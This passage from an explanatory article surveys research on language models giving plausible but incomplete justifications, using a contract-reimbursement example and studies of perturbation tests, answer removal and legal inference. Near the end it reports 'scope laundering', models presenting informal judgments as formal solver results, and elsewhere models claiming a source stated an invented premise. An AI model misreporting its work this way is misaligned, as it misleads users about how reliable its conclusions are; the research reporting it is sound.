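# Why language models give plausible but incomplete justifications in law, medicine and finance

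## What makes a justification plausible but incomplete?

When a large language model answers a question about a contract, a symptom or an investment, it usually includes a justification, meaning the reasons it gives for its answer. A justification can read well and contain nothing false, yet leave out a step the conclusion needs, such as considering another meaning of a clause or a second possible diagnosis, or noticing that a figure is missing from the accounts. Researchers are still working out how often this happens, and how much of it comes from models responding to familiar wording instead of reasoning through what follows from each possibility.

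A hypothetical contract illustrates the problem. Clause 4 reads, "The Company shall reimburse travel costs and meals approved in advance." Clause 5 requires advance approval for any single travel cost above $500. An employee takes ten trips at $400 each without asking for approval, then claims reimbursement. How much does the Company owe?

Suppose a model concludes that an employee's claim fails because clause 4 requires approval and the employee had none. This justification is plausible because it has the rule, fact and conclusion of a legal argument, but it is incomplete because it relies on an unstated assumption about what the words "approved in advance" apply to.

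If the words govern both travel costs and meals, every travel cost needs approval. None of the ten had it, so the Company owes $0. Clause 5 adds nothing on this reading, because clause 4 already requires approval for every trip, whatever its cost. If the words govern only meals, the Company must reimburse unapproved travel unless clause 5 applies. Since $400 is below the threshold, the Company owes 10 × $400 = $4,000. On this reading, clause 5 serves to control expensive trips.

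Lawyers interpret sentences like this using conventions called canons, which conflict. The last-antecedent canon attaches a trailing phrase to the nearest item, here meals, while the series-qualifier canon attaches it to the whole of a parallel list. Garner, in *Bryan Garner on Words*, recalls that he and Justice Antonin Scalia coined the name "series-qualifier canon" to counter misuse of the last-antecedent canon. Judges still disagree about which canon to apply. Randall and Solan (2023) discuss *Lockhart v. United States*, a 2016 Supreme Court case in which Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, preferred the series-qualifier canon.

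A real dispute with the same grammar reached a US appeals court in 2024. An accounting firm's audit of a food company had gone badly, and the firm's insurance covered a list of services that included accounting and ended with the words "for financial institutions". In *ECB USA, Inc. v. Chubb Insurance Company of New Jersey*, Judge Brasher (2024) held that those words limited every service on the list, so the insurer owed nothing. The judge relied partly on grammar, but also reasoned that almost any business consulting could draw on expertise in accounting, so the words would limit nothing if they did not apply to accounting.

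Grammar and purpose supported the same reading in that case, but they conflict in the reimbursement example. The parallel list favours $0, while the aim of giving every clause some effect favours $4,000. As Brasher stressed, canons are rules of thumb that other evidence of meaning can defeat, so a court might well decide that clause 5 is a redundant reminder and that the employee gets nothing. The tempting answer of $0 may therefore be right, but its justification is incomplete because it gives no reason for preferring the reading it depends on. An employee who trusts it may drop a $4,000 claim that a lawyer would have pressed.

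### How a model produces an answer and its reasons

A language model learns about contracts from examples, not from rules that developers write into it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, explains that developers train these systems on very large collections of examples, and that the training procedure adjusts the strengths of millions or billions of internal connections whenever the output is wrong. The basic training task for a language model is to predict the next piece of a text. To write a reply, the model computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

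A language model produces its conclusion and its reasons by the same process. If "the Company owes nothing" appears first, the model writes the reasons as a continuation of a text that already contains that conclusion. The process does not force the model to check the rival reading, but the model could still check it, since predicting the next sentence of a careful legal opinion may take a good deal of legal reasoning. How a model generates text therefore does not by itself determine whether its reasons are complete.

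Many models now write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning set down before the final answer. A reasoning model is one that its developers have trained to write a long chain of thought. The extra steps give a model room to try both readings of clause 4 before committing to either, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits the technique with marked gains in mathematics, coding and science. (Whether the written steps reflect what actually produced the answer is a separate question, known as faithfulness.)

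A long chain of reasoning can rest on a starting point the user never gave. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) gave DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, problems with the question removed. In the six examples shown, R1 supplied its own question in the first paragraph of its reasoning, worked on it at length, and answered it. Because these examples were chosen and other models have since overtaken R1, they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

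Researchers usually measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for scoring and comparing systems. Many benchmarks mark only the final answer, so if the answer key for the reimbursement question lists $0, the tempting reply earns full marks. Some researchers also grade the reasoning. The coding scheme in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), for example, labels a correct answer a "lucky guess" if it rests on invalid or irrelevant reasoning. But the tempting justification might not get this label, because its reasoning is relevant and is valid on one of the two readings. Its flaw is an omission, which a grader can notice only by knowing what should have been included.

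### Three kinds of gap

An alternative reading is another meaning that the same text or facts could support, and the reimbursement answer fails because it doesn't consider one. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) describe a related failure in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the deliberation and argument through which people would normally decide what it means. They do not object to every such choice, since a model that listed every meaning of every word would be useless, but the choice matters in the contract because $4,000 depends on it.

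Facts, like words, can be read in more than one way. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026), a benchmark from the company Clio AI, contains 223 professional tasks in which the obvious framing leads to the wrong analysis. In one, a buyer offers to acquire a company, with a 48-hour deadline and 60 days of exclusivity. Models tended to value the company from its projected cash flows. An experienced negotiator would have asked why the buyer was in such a hurry and suspected that the buyer thought the price was low. The best of the 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, met all the essential criteria on 27.9% of tasks. Responses that did not meet them all still met about half of the non-essential criteria, so much competent work went into the wrong problem. The models could also explain the relevant concept when asked about it directly.

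That pass rate depends on essential criteria that reflect one expert reading of each situation, and practitioners might dispute some of them. Newer models have also appeared since April 2026, and their pass rate may differ. The contrast between explaining a concept and applying it unprompted is a more useful finding than the pass rate, because it suggests that some omissions do not come from missing knowledge.

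An unstated assumption is a premise that the conclusion needs but that neither the source nor the answer states. Even the $4,000 answer assumes that each trip is a separate travel cost. If the employee had bought all ten trips as a package on one invoice, clause 5 might apply to the total. Arguments that leave out a premise are very common, and have been called enthymemes in rhetoric since Aristotle. The omission does harm when the reader has no way of knowing that the conclusion depends on the missing premise.

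Lawyers in particular rely on background norms that no contract spells out. Wang and Gilpin (2026), in *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic*, accept this as sound legal practice, even where the text does not strictly entail the conclusion, meaning that the conclusion could be false even if the premises were true. They object to reasoning that relies on assumptions without stating them, which they call assumption injection.

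There are better ways to handle a missing premise. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, sort responses into five types and attach a reward to each for use in training. Suppose that the employee asks what the Company owes for ten unapproved trips, with the meals-only reading agreed, and forgets to mention the price:

| Type of response | What the model might write | Reward |
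|---|---|---|
| Ask | What did each trip cost? | 1.0 |
| Answer conditionally | Ten times the cost of a trip, if each cost $500 or less | 0.6 |
| Abstain | There is not enough information to give an amount | 0.3 |
| State the assumption | Assuming $400 a trip, the Company owes $4,000 | −0.3 |
| Invent silently | The Company owes $4,000 | −1.0 |

The numbers reflect a preference rather than a measurement, and the order is debatable. An answer that states its assumption lets the employee correct it, unlike a bare refusal, and many human advisers work that way. The answer in the bottom row is the clear failure because it gives the employee no sign that anything was missing.

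The remaining kind of gap occurs when a justification mentions a relevant fact but ignores it in the conclusion. For example, an answer to the reimbursement question might mention that clause 5 requires approval only above $500, and then conclude that the Company owes nothing because the employee had no approval.

*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured something very similar in questions about cause and effect. In one scenario, golfers who use a certain brand of ball score better, but they also have more experience and train harder. A model makes this kind of error if it points out the difference in experience but still endorses the claim that the ball lowers scores. Across 1,000 cases with similar traps, five models named the flaw in 77% to 91% of cases. In 48% to 55% of all cases, they named it but gave a final answer that ignored it.

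The models in that test ran from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all well behind current systems. The figure also depends heavily on the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate of unheeded flaws, at 55%. But Geng and colleagues also counted how often models mistook a tempting association for a cause, using a separate set of 1,360 cases from the same benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 1.5% of cases and the newer GPT-5.2 in 3.7%. So "about half" applies to one set of questions and one way of scoring them, and isn't a general rate at which models ignore what they have noticed.

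A longer procedure gives a model more points at which it can stop early. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) had models follow the manuals for medical diagnosis coding and US federal sentencing, then examined 50 failed attempts. Some coding attempts ended before the model had fully searched for secondary diagnoses, and some sentencing attempts ended before it had finished calculating the offense level. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot give a failure rate, but it shows how an answer can follow the right manual correctly and still be unfinished.

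### Incomplete reasons and invented ones

All of these gaps differ from fabrication, the failure people most often associate with language models. A model fabricates when it presents something invented as fact, such as a court case that never took place or a "clause 9" in a contract with eight clauses. A reader can catch many fabrications by looking them up. For that reason, Wang and Gilpin consider invented citations a largely manageable problem and worry more about answers that cite a real source but claim more than it supports. Looking things up does not help with the tempting reimbursement answer, because clause 4 exists and the quotation is accurate.

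The two failures can occur together, as in the bottom row of the table, where an invented price is also the unstated assumption. An experiment in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) shows how easily one leads to the other. The problem described a seller called Jones and gave no prices. When the question added only that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for the total in dollars, the model replied that the total could not be worked out. When the question instead began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42.

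That second answer is not plainly wrong, because "given that" can introduce a supposition, and $42 is correct on that supposition. A careful reply would have mentioned that the price came from the question, not the problem. With other passages, models sometimes wrote that the passage stated the invented premise, which is a fabrication because it makes a false claim about a source.

### Between surface cues and structural reasoning

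A model may produce the tempting answer because it responds to a surface cue, a word, phrase or format that often accompanies an answer but does not establish it. The contract includes "approved in advance" and the facts include "without approval", and in many texts that pair comes before a refusal to pay. Structural reasoning instead works out what follows from the facts and rules under each possible reading. Here that means computing both results, $0 and $4,000, and checking what effect clause 5 would have in each case.

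While preparing *KWBench*, Maloo found that models gave too much weight to details that stood out, such as a line set apart from the rest or a fact introduced with "interestingly". He rewrote those passages in the tone of the surrounding material, so that a model had to understand the situation to see which detail mattered. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reviews research on legal questions in which the strongest models were less sensitive than smaller ones to how a prompt framed the question. Those models still gave some implausible answers when they had to choose yes or no.

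Most real answers draw on both cue and structure, so the two are best treated as the ends of a range. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) directly estimates the mix. People and models read a contract with one clause hidden and had to infer from the rest what the clause provided. Lay participants were right about half the time, twice the rate of chance, and the models were right 88% of the time. About two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals, and about one-third from inferences based on the specific wording. Even with the whole contract withheld, the models identified the parties' choice more than half the time.

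In this experiment, the models relied mostly on general expectations, and they did well. Someone who knows what contracts usually provide will be right about most contracts. Errors are more likely when a contract is unusual, although the models also beat every human group on unusual deals. Relying on familiar patterns is therefore a problem only when the particular text departs from the pattern and the answer follows the pattern anyway.

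People, including judges, take shortcuts too, such as assuming that most others read a contract the way they do. *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, 2008) reports a survey of 120 members of the public and 64 judges about insurance disputes on which courts had disagreed. In one scenario, participants judged whether workers who fell ill after breathing contaminated sand had been harmed by "pollution". Of the laypeople who read it, 45% said yes and 42% said no, and both groups estimated that more than 60% of others would agree with them. In another scenario, a blast had damaged a nearby house, and 7 of 31 judges classed the damage as "earth movement". Those seven estimated on average that 71% of judges would agree, but only 23% did. Readers who expect others to share their reading of a clause have little reason to write down an alternative.

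It would therefore be unfair to compare models with perfect reasoning. It is more useful to ask how often they take shortcuts, in what circumstances, and how easily a reader can tell. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that shortcuts are harder to see in a model's answer than in an institution's. Users tend to take a model's polished reply as final, whereas a court or medical body reaches its interpretation through a known procedure, under its own name, and others can appeal or dispute it. They have not measured this, but the insurance case supports it. Brasher's 28-page opinion sets out the rejected reading and the canon that supports it, then explains why that reading fails, so a lawyer who thinks the court got it wrong can find the exact step to challenge.

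## How can a test tell reliance on cues from reasoning?

A correct answer rarely shows whether a model relied on surface cues or reasoning, because both lead to the same answer on most questions. Researchers try to tell them apart with perturbation tests, in which they change a question in a controlled way and compare the model's answers before and after. The answer should change if the edit alters a decisive fact and stay the same if the edit doesn't affect the logic.

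The reimbursement contract can illustrate the main test designs. Suppose both sides agree that "approved in advance" applies only to meals, so the Company owes $4,000 for ten unapproved trips at $400 each.

| Test | What the tester does | What a model that reasons should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Writes "authorised beforehand" instead of "approved in advance" | $4,000 |
| Minimal pair (two items that differ in one decisive fact) | Raises the cost of each trip to $600 | $0, because clause 5 now applies |
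| Answer removal | Lists several amounts, with "none of the above" in place of $4,000 | None of the above |
| Missing premise | Deletes the cost of a trip | The amount depends on the missing cost |
| Removed hint | Deletes a note that says "multiply trips by cost" | $4,000 |
| Solver comparison | Writes the clauses as formal rules and runs a program on them | The same amount as the program |

A model that relies on cues should fail some of these tests, but one that reasons well may fail them too, because rewording, for instance, can accidentally make a question harder or change its meaning. Lawyers might well disagree about whether "authorised" means the same as "approved".

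### Word overlap in sentence pairs

One of the clearest early experiments concerned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models had learned to answer "yes" whenever the first sentence contained all the words of the second. This shortcut gives the right answer when the first sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the second is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one when the first is "The actor was paid by the judge", because then the judge paid the actor.

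In the standard training set, 2,158 examples supported the shortcut and only 261 contradicted it. McCoy and colleagues built 30,000 new sentence pairs, and on half of them the shortcut, or a narrower version of it, gave the wrong answer. Four models trained on the standard set were almost always right when the shortcut worked, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when it failed. Guessing would have given 50%. BERT, one of the best models of the time, scored 84% on ordinary test questions but 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

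Scores this far below chance are much better evidence of a shortcut than an ordinary drop in accuracy. Harder questions push a model towards guessing, but these models were wrong almost every time, in the way the shortcut predicts. People did not show that pattern. Online workers found the sentences fairly tricky, averaging 76%, but did about equally well whether the right answer was yes (75%) or no (77%).

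After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in the test to the training set, most of the models did very well on the test. BERT could probably already tell subjects from objects, but the original training examples seldom required it to. But when the researchers left out of training the examples in which a passive sentence did entail the second one, BERT got all of those wrong. It had probably learned a new shortcut, which was to answer "no" whenever the first sentence was passive.

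Later language models do better. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, measured GPT-4o at 82% on the whole test, compared with 52% for their own version of BERT. Adding a formal outline of each sentence's meaning raised GPT-4o's score to 87%, but they found that the outline mostly exaggerated small differences between the sentences. This made the model answer "no" more often, which is the right answer wherever the shortcut fails. On an ordinary test, the same addition cut accuracy from 91% to 75%. A model can therefore improve on a test of one bias by acquiring the opposite bias, so testers need to look at the kinds of error as well as the total.

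### Irrelevant clauses in arithmetic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a well-known perturbation test, turned 100 school arithmetic questions from a popular benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals. The researchers hypothesised that current models could not reason logically and were reproducing steps from their training data.

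Later work has weakened this part of the evidence. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models using a method that doesn't treat the 50 versions of a question as independent. Only 8 models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and controlling for this accounted for half of the remaining cases. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results would not be significant under the assumptions some critics prefer, but they don't think this matters much. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, at 95% on the originals and 94.9% on the new versions.

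A second experiment in the same paper is harder to dismiss, and Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine it. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause to each problem that sounded relevant but did not change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but the model o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. With clauses like this, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and that of o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%.

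Subtracting is an understandable mistake if a model has seen many problems in which every number matters. A reader might also reasonably assume that a question would mention only relevant details. That assumption doesn't justify subtracting the small kiwis, because they still count as kiwis. It better justifies subtracting the donated items in a question that asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each. The researchers did not give these problems to people, so nobody knows how many schoolchildren would make the same mistakes.

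*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) made problems longer by adding two clauses that affected the answer. The score of one reasoning model, o1-preview, rose slightly, from 92.7% to 94.0%. The other reasoning model tested, o1-mini, fell from 94.5% to 89.1%, almost as much as GPT-4o, which fell from 94.9% to 88.0%. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. On hard questions about the most complex plausible sentences, a Claude model scored 18.0% without extended reasoning and 58.8% with it. It gained even more on implausible sentences, where general knowledge helps less, which suggests that it was following the grammar. Gemini and DeepSeek models gained more on plausible sentences, so the benefit may not always come from better tracking of structure.

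### Removing the correct answer

Answer-removal tests are popular because researchers can apply them automatically to almost any multiple-choice benchmark. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". They argued that a model that understood the subject could still rule out the other options, while one relying on memory would have no memorised answer to recognise. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% on MMLU, a public benchmark covering 57 subjects, and by 50% on a private set of university-entrance questions.

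Those percentages are relative to each model's original score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, fell from 86% to 40% on MMLU in English, a drop of 46 percentage points, or 53% of its original score. Reasoning models lost less, with o3-mini falling from 89% to 65%. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the same test to medicine and wrote that a drop would suggest pattern matching instead of reasoning.

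A fall in accuracy on these questions doesn't by itself show that a model relied on cues, because the model must work out that none of the listed options is correct and then select "none". A model might reason correctly on 90 questions out of 100 but avoid "none" on 30% of those 90. It would lose 27 answers, and its accuracy would fall from 90% to 63% with no loss of subject reasoning. Another model might reason correctly on only 63 questions and get the other 27 right in the original test by recognising a familiar option. If it never chose "none" by luck, it would get the same two scores as the first model.

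There are good reasons to suspect that models avoid "None of the above". It is usually wrong in ordinary exams, and Sánchez Salido and colleagues think that models have probably learned this. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 9% on the altered English questions, well below random guessing. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) suggests that models also pick whichever option seems least wrong, which works only when the list contains a right answer.

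The control for this problem is a set of items where "none" is offered and wrong. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) included such items in a test of 28 models. Scores stayed close to normal when "none" was wrong and fell by 30–50% when it was right, so merely offering the option didn't cause the drop. Accuracy on the control isn't enough to show that a model is reasoning, since a model that recognises familiar answers would also do well. The errors are more informative, because a model with no bias against "none" should choose it about as often as other wrong options, while a model that avoids "none" should hardly ever choose it.

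Tam and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on questions with a "none" option. Its accuracy when "none" was right rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its score on standard questions stayed at about 63%. The model probably didn't learn enough about the subjects to explain this gain, because that would have raised its standard score too. But its accuracy on the control items fell from 64.1% to 54.7%, so part of the improvement probably came from choosing "none" more often in general.

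In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models addition problems with two answer choices and told them to reply only with A or B. GPT-4o scored 100% when one option was right. When both were wrong, it objected or supplied the right answer less than 1% of the time, even when warned that the right answer might not be listed. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked an option when the choices were unrelated words such as "chair" and "apple". These models followed the instruction too literally, which is a real weakness but has little to do with whether they can add.

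Góral and colleagues found the same bias in human participants in a parallel study, and Tam and colleagues cite earlier research in which students' average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418 when "none of the above" was correct. That relative drop of about a third is within the range for the models, though the comparison is rough because the students answered different questions. The students' lower scores do not show that they could not reason.

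The most useful recent version of the test rules out ignorance as an explanation for wrong answers. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, used only mathematics questions that a model had answered correctly on every repeated run. They then deleted the right option and told the model to abstain if no valid option remained. GPT-5 still picked a wrong option 10.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 19.4% and Gemini 3.0 Flash 9.1%. Gemini's rate was 31.2% when the instructions mentioned a penalty for wrong answers but didn't say that every option might be invalid. The clearer instruction removed more than two-thirds of Gemini's failures, though it added no mathematical information. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

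Mathematics may be an easier case, because a model can calculate the answer and then find that it isn't among the options. In other subjects, it often has to compare the options. On a smaller set of questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option 42.2% of the time, compared with 12.8% in mathematics. Kim and Jung warn that the two sets also differ in other ways.

A bias against "none of the above" does not fully explain why models fail to choose it. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna Decisions and two other models, which chose "none of the above" in 93–100% of lists made up of random wrong options. They chose it in 79–88% of general-knowledge questions with more plausible wrong options, but in only 7–37% of lists from European Court of Human Rights cases. A fixed bias would have lowered all of these figures. The models seem to have more trouble rejecting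 an option that looks right, which is closer to the failure that answer-removal tests are supposed to detect. Wording also matters, as *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that on difficult medical cases GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about twice as often as "I don't know" when either would have been correct.

### Missing facts, removed hints and solvers

Missing-premise tests have the opposite problem, because a model may decline to answer without noticing that anything is missing. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added "Unknown" as a third option to true-or-false logic problems. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, as models switched to "Unknown" on many problems they had previously solved. Replacing "Unknown" with random, unrelated words had a similar effect. A fair test therefore needs a complete version of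 each question alongside the incomplete one, and should preferably ask the model to name the missing fact.

When a tester removes a hint, such as the formula for a financial calculation, a lower score may mean that the model relied on it as a cue, or that the hint contained information anyone would need. Removing the question and leaving only the options is a more direct way to look for cues. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) did this with four-option legal questions, where guessing gives 25%. GPT-5.6 scored at least 46% under each of five phrasings of the prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at least 31%, while Amazon's Nova Pro stayed at chance. The options evidently contain clues that some models can use. Some of those clues may be legitimate, since a model that knows the law can reject an option that misstates it. A model that can guess without the question may also still read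 the question carefully when it has one.

A solver is a program that checks by fixed logical rules whether statements can all be true together. Its answers can serve as an answer key because they don't depend on familiar wording. But someone first has to translate the text into formal rules, and may resolve an ambiguity, such as the one in clause 4, without noticing. A model can also match the solver's answer by guessing. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) points out that a model can get a deceptively high score by answering "satisfiable", meaning that all the rules can hold at once, too often. Its tests therefore also required the model to give specific true and false values that satisfied every rule, which a program could check.

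Many studies use a second model to prepare or score the tests, which introduces errors of its own. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini translated the answers of 38 models into formal notation. The researchers hid the original premises from it, which made it less likely to correct faulty answers, and their spot checks found no mistakes. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide which questions could sensibly have "none" as the answer after the correct option was deleted, and it agreed with people on only 72.4% of a 200-question sample. Where they disagreed, one of the remaining options might be defensible, and a model could lose marks for choosing it. For example, if the correct answer is "a fetus" and a tester deletes it, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice.

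Falls in accuracy are harder to interpret when a model has seen the benchmark questions during training, a problem called contamination. Memory may raise the score on the original question but not on the altered one, so the fall partly measures memory and is weak evidence of how the model handles new problems. Sánchez Salido and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 57% on public questions and 50% on private ones, and they take the difference as a sign of contamination. But the two sets also differ in subject and difficulty, and another of their comparisons doesn't support this explanation. Contamination should produce larger falls in a benchmark's original language than in translation, but the average falls were slightly larger in translation for both MMLU, the public set (58.4% against 56.9%), and the private questions (50.2% against 49.8%).

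Small samples add further uncertainty. The medical test by Bedi and colleagues had 68 questions, and the estimated fall for DeepSeek-R1 was about 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3 to 19.

### Absent reasoning or uneven reasoning?

Researchers disagree about whether a drop in accuracy on altered questions shows that a model does not reason at all or that it reasons unevenly. Those who think it does not reason argue that anyone who understands how to count fruit should get the same total when told that a few were small. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as taking logical steps towards a novel goal, so on their view success on familiar questions proves little and small variations are the real test. The errors also look more like matching words to operations than like occasional slips. Models tended to turn the word "discount" into a multiplication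 whatever the context, and several still failed after seeing eight worked solutions to the same underlying problem.

The argument that models reason rests mainly on the problems they still solve. When problems had unfamiliar numbers and an irrelevant clause, o1-preview solved 77% of them, without a list of options from which to guess or recognise the answer. The failures are also too varied for a single missing ability to explain them. Długosz and colleagues found that some models lost track of which number belonged to which object, others struggled with the arithmetic, and others did worse when they had to follow a format at the same time. In five of the eight models with a significant change, the effect disappeared under all four alternative prompt formats.

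For recent models, uneven reasoning is the better explanation. To show that a model relies on cues instead of reasoning, a test would have to produce a result like BERT's, with nearly perfect scores when the cue is right and nearly zero when it is wrong. Even BERT improved greatly with different training examples. Uneven reasoning can still do a lot of harm if the failures cluster in unusual cases, which barely affect an average score.

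## Do models follow a legal text through its possible readings?

Lawyers need to know whether a contract guarantees something or merely makes it likely. Sentence-pair tests, like the one that exposed BERT's shortcuts, can check whether models keep the two apart. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, paired passages from real non-disclosure agreements with statements about what each agreement provides. Five models had to choose between three labels:

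- Entailed: the statement must be true if the passage is. A passage under which nothing gives the recipient any right to the information entails that the agreement grants no such right.
- Contradicted: the passage and the statement cannot both be true. A duty to return or destroy all of the information contradicts a statement that the recipient may keep some.
- Neutral: everything else, including statements that follow only with the help of an extra assumption.

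Most of the trouble comes from the label "neutral", which means that a text neither entails nor contradicts a statement. One agreement allowed the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Strictly, this does not limit the recipient to purposes stated in the agreement, although it may seem to. The parties may have shared the information for a purpose that the agreement never mentions.

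The passages came from ContractNLI, a public dataset whose original labels reflect ordinary interpretation. Wang and colleagues relabelled 500 examples by strict logic (their text gives 400, but their counts add up to 500). They moved 71 statements from entailed to neutral, about a third of those that had started as entailed. They then added 110 reworded statements that supplied a missing assumption, and measured the models' accuracy in four ways:

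| Model | Plain prompt | Structured prompt | Model reasons over formulas | Solver runs on formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Always answering "neutral" would have scored 48%. The plain prompt contained the guidelines that the human annotators used. The structured prompt gave instructions for turning the text into logical formulas but asked only for a label. In the last two columns, the model wrote the formulas, and then either the model or a solver determined what followed from them.

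With the plain prompt, the models' most common mistake was to call a neutral statement entailed. They did this in 12–30% of all answers, depending on the model, and made the reverse mistake in 1–10%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called about two in five neutral statements entailed. These errors look like the assumption injection, or reliance on unstated premises, that Wang and Gilpin describe.

The structured prompt on its own lowered every model's accuracy, by 4 to 16 percentage points, and every model labeled more neutral statements as entailed. The cause may be the instruction to state the background assumptions of contract practice as premises, since asking a model to look for assumptions may give it more of them to use.

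Reasoning over written formulas gave the best results for three of the five models and raised Claude's accuracy by 20 points. But it led DeepSeek and GPT-OSS to accept too little rather than assume too much. They called entailed statements neutral in 26% and 18% of all answers, respectively. Whether a model assumes too much or accepts too little can therefore depend on how the task is set out.

### What a lawyer may properly assume

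A serious objection to counting all of this as error is that lawyers properly rely on unwritten background norms, such as the norm that contractual duties exclude illegal conduct. Wang and colleagues accept that many of the inferences they reclassified are legally sound.

At least one of their labels looks too strict, even as a matter of logic. An agreement covered everything disclosed, whatever the "way or form" of disclosure. They labelled the statement that confidential information may include spoken information as neutral, because treating speech as a form of disclosure requires a further assumption. Few lawyers would hesitate to make that assumption, and a model that made it would not harm the client.

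The human annotators also had trouble telling entailed statements from neutral ones. Two of them, working separately, agreed on 81% of labels, and most of their disagreements were about this distinction. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.627. A logician settled the disagreements. At its best, Claude matched the final labels 83% of the time, about as often as the two annotators agreed with each other, so it is hard to read much into its remaining errors.

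The test also gave models no way to do what a careful adviser would do, which is to answer "yes, provided that the agreement states a purpose". A model that knew perfectly well that it was making an assumption had to pick one of three labels anyway. The results show that models often make assumptions that the text doesn't support, but not how often they would have mentioned them if they had had the chance. (Wang and colleagues suggest using a solver to find the smallest set of assumptions that would settle the question, so that a lawyer can accept or reject them.)

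### Formal results without the formal work

Wang and colleagues told each model to classify the statements by running a solver on its formulas, and separately ran a real solver, Z3, on the same formulas. A more worrying finding was that the models often reported a statement as entailed or contradicted when Z3 returned neutral. The researchers call this scope laundering, because it makes an informal judgment look like the result of a formal procedure. It occurred in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen after excluding invalid formulas.

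A model that reasons over formulas in words can only predict what a solver would return, so the instruction may be partly to blame. The model could still have labelled its output as a prediction.

All five models' labels were right more often than the solver's results from the models' own formulas, so a mismatch with the solver does not mean that the model's label was wrong. Much of the gap for DeepSeek and Llama came from code that still failed after three rounds of repair, which happened in 24% and 29% of cases respectively. All of Claude's code eventually ran, but the solver still scored 74.5% against Claude's 83.0%. Claude probably left things out of its formulas that it took into account when it gave its own label. When that happens, the label can be right, but the formulas are a poor justification because they do not support it.

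The opposite failure was rarer. The solver correctly found that the formulas settled the question, but the model missed it, in 0.7% of cases for GPT-OSS and 4.4% for Claude.

Using a real solver removes the pretence, but the model can still add assumptions when it translates the text. One model translated a passage that required either party to return all materials on request. It added permissions and obligations that were not in the passage, and a solver would have treated them as part of the contract.

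Translating a legal text into formulas can also settle an ambiguity, such as the one in clause 4 of the reimbursement contract, without anyone noticing. To follow both readings, someone has to notice the ambiguity and write a set of formulas for each reading. The experiment did not test whether models would do this.

### Asking a model what words ordinarily mean

American courts often give legal language its ordinary meaning, the one that a typical speaker of English would understand. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has experimented with asking models directly for that meaning. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, he asked about "landscaping", because the question was whether a contractor's insurance policy that covered landscaping also covered installing an in-ground trampoline. In *United States v. Deleon*, he asked about "physically restrained", because the question was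 whether that described people who were threatened with a gun.

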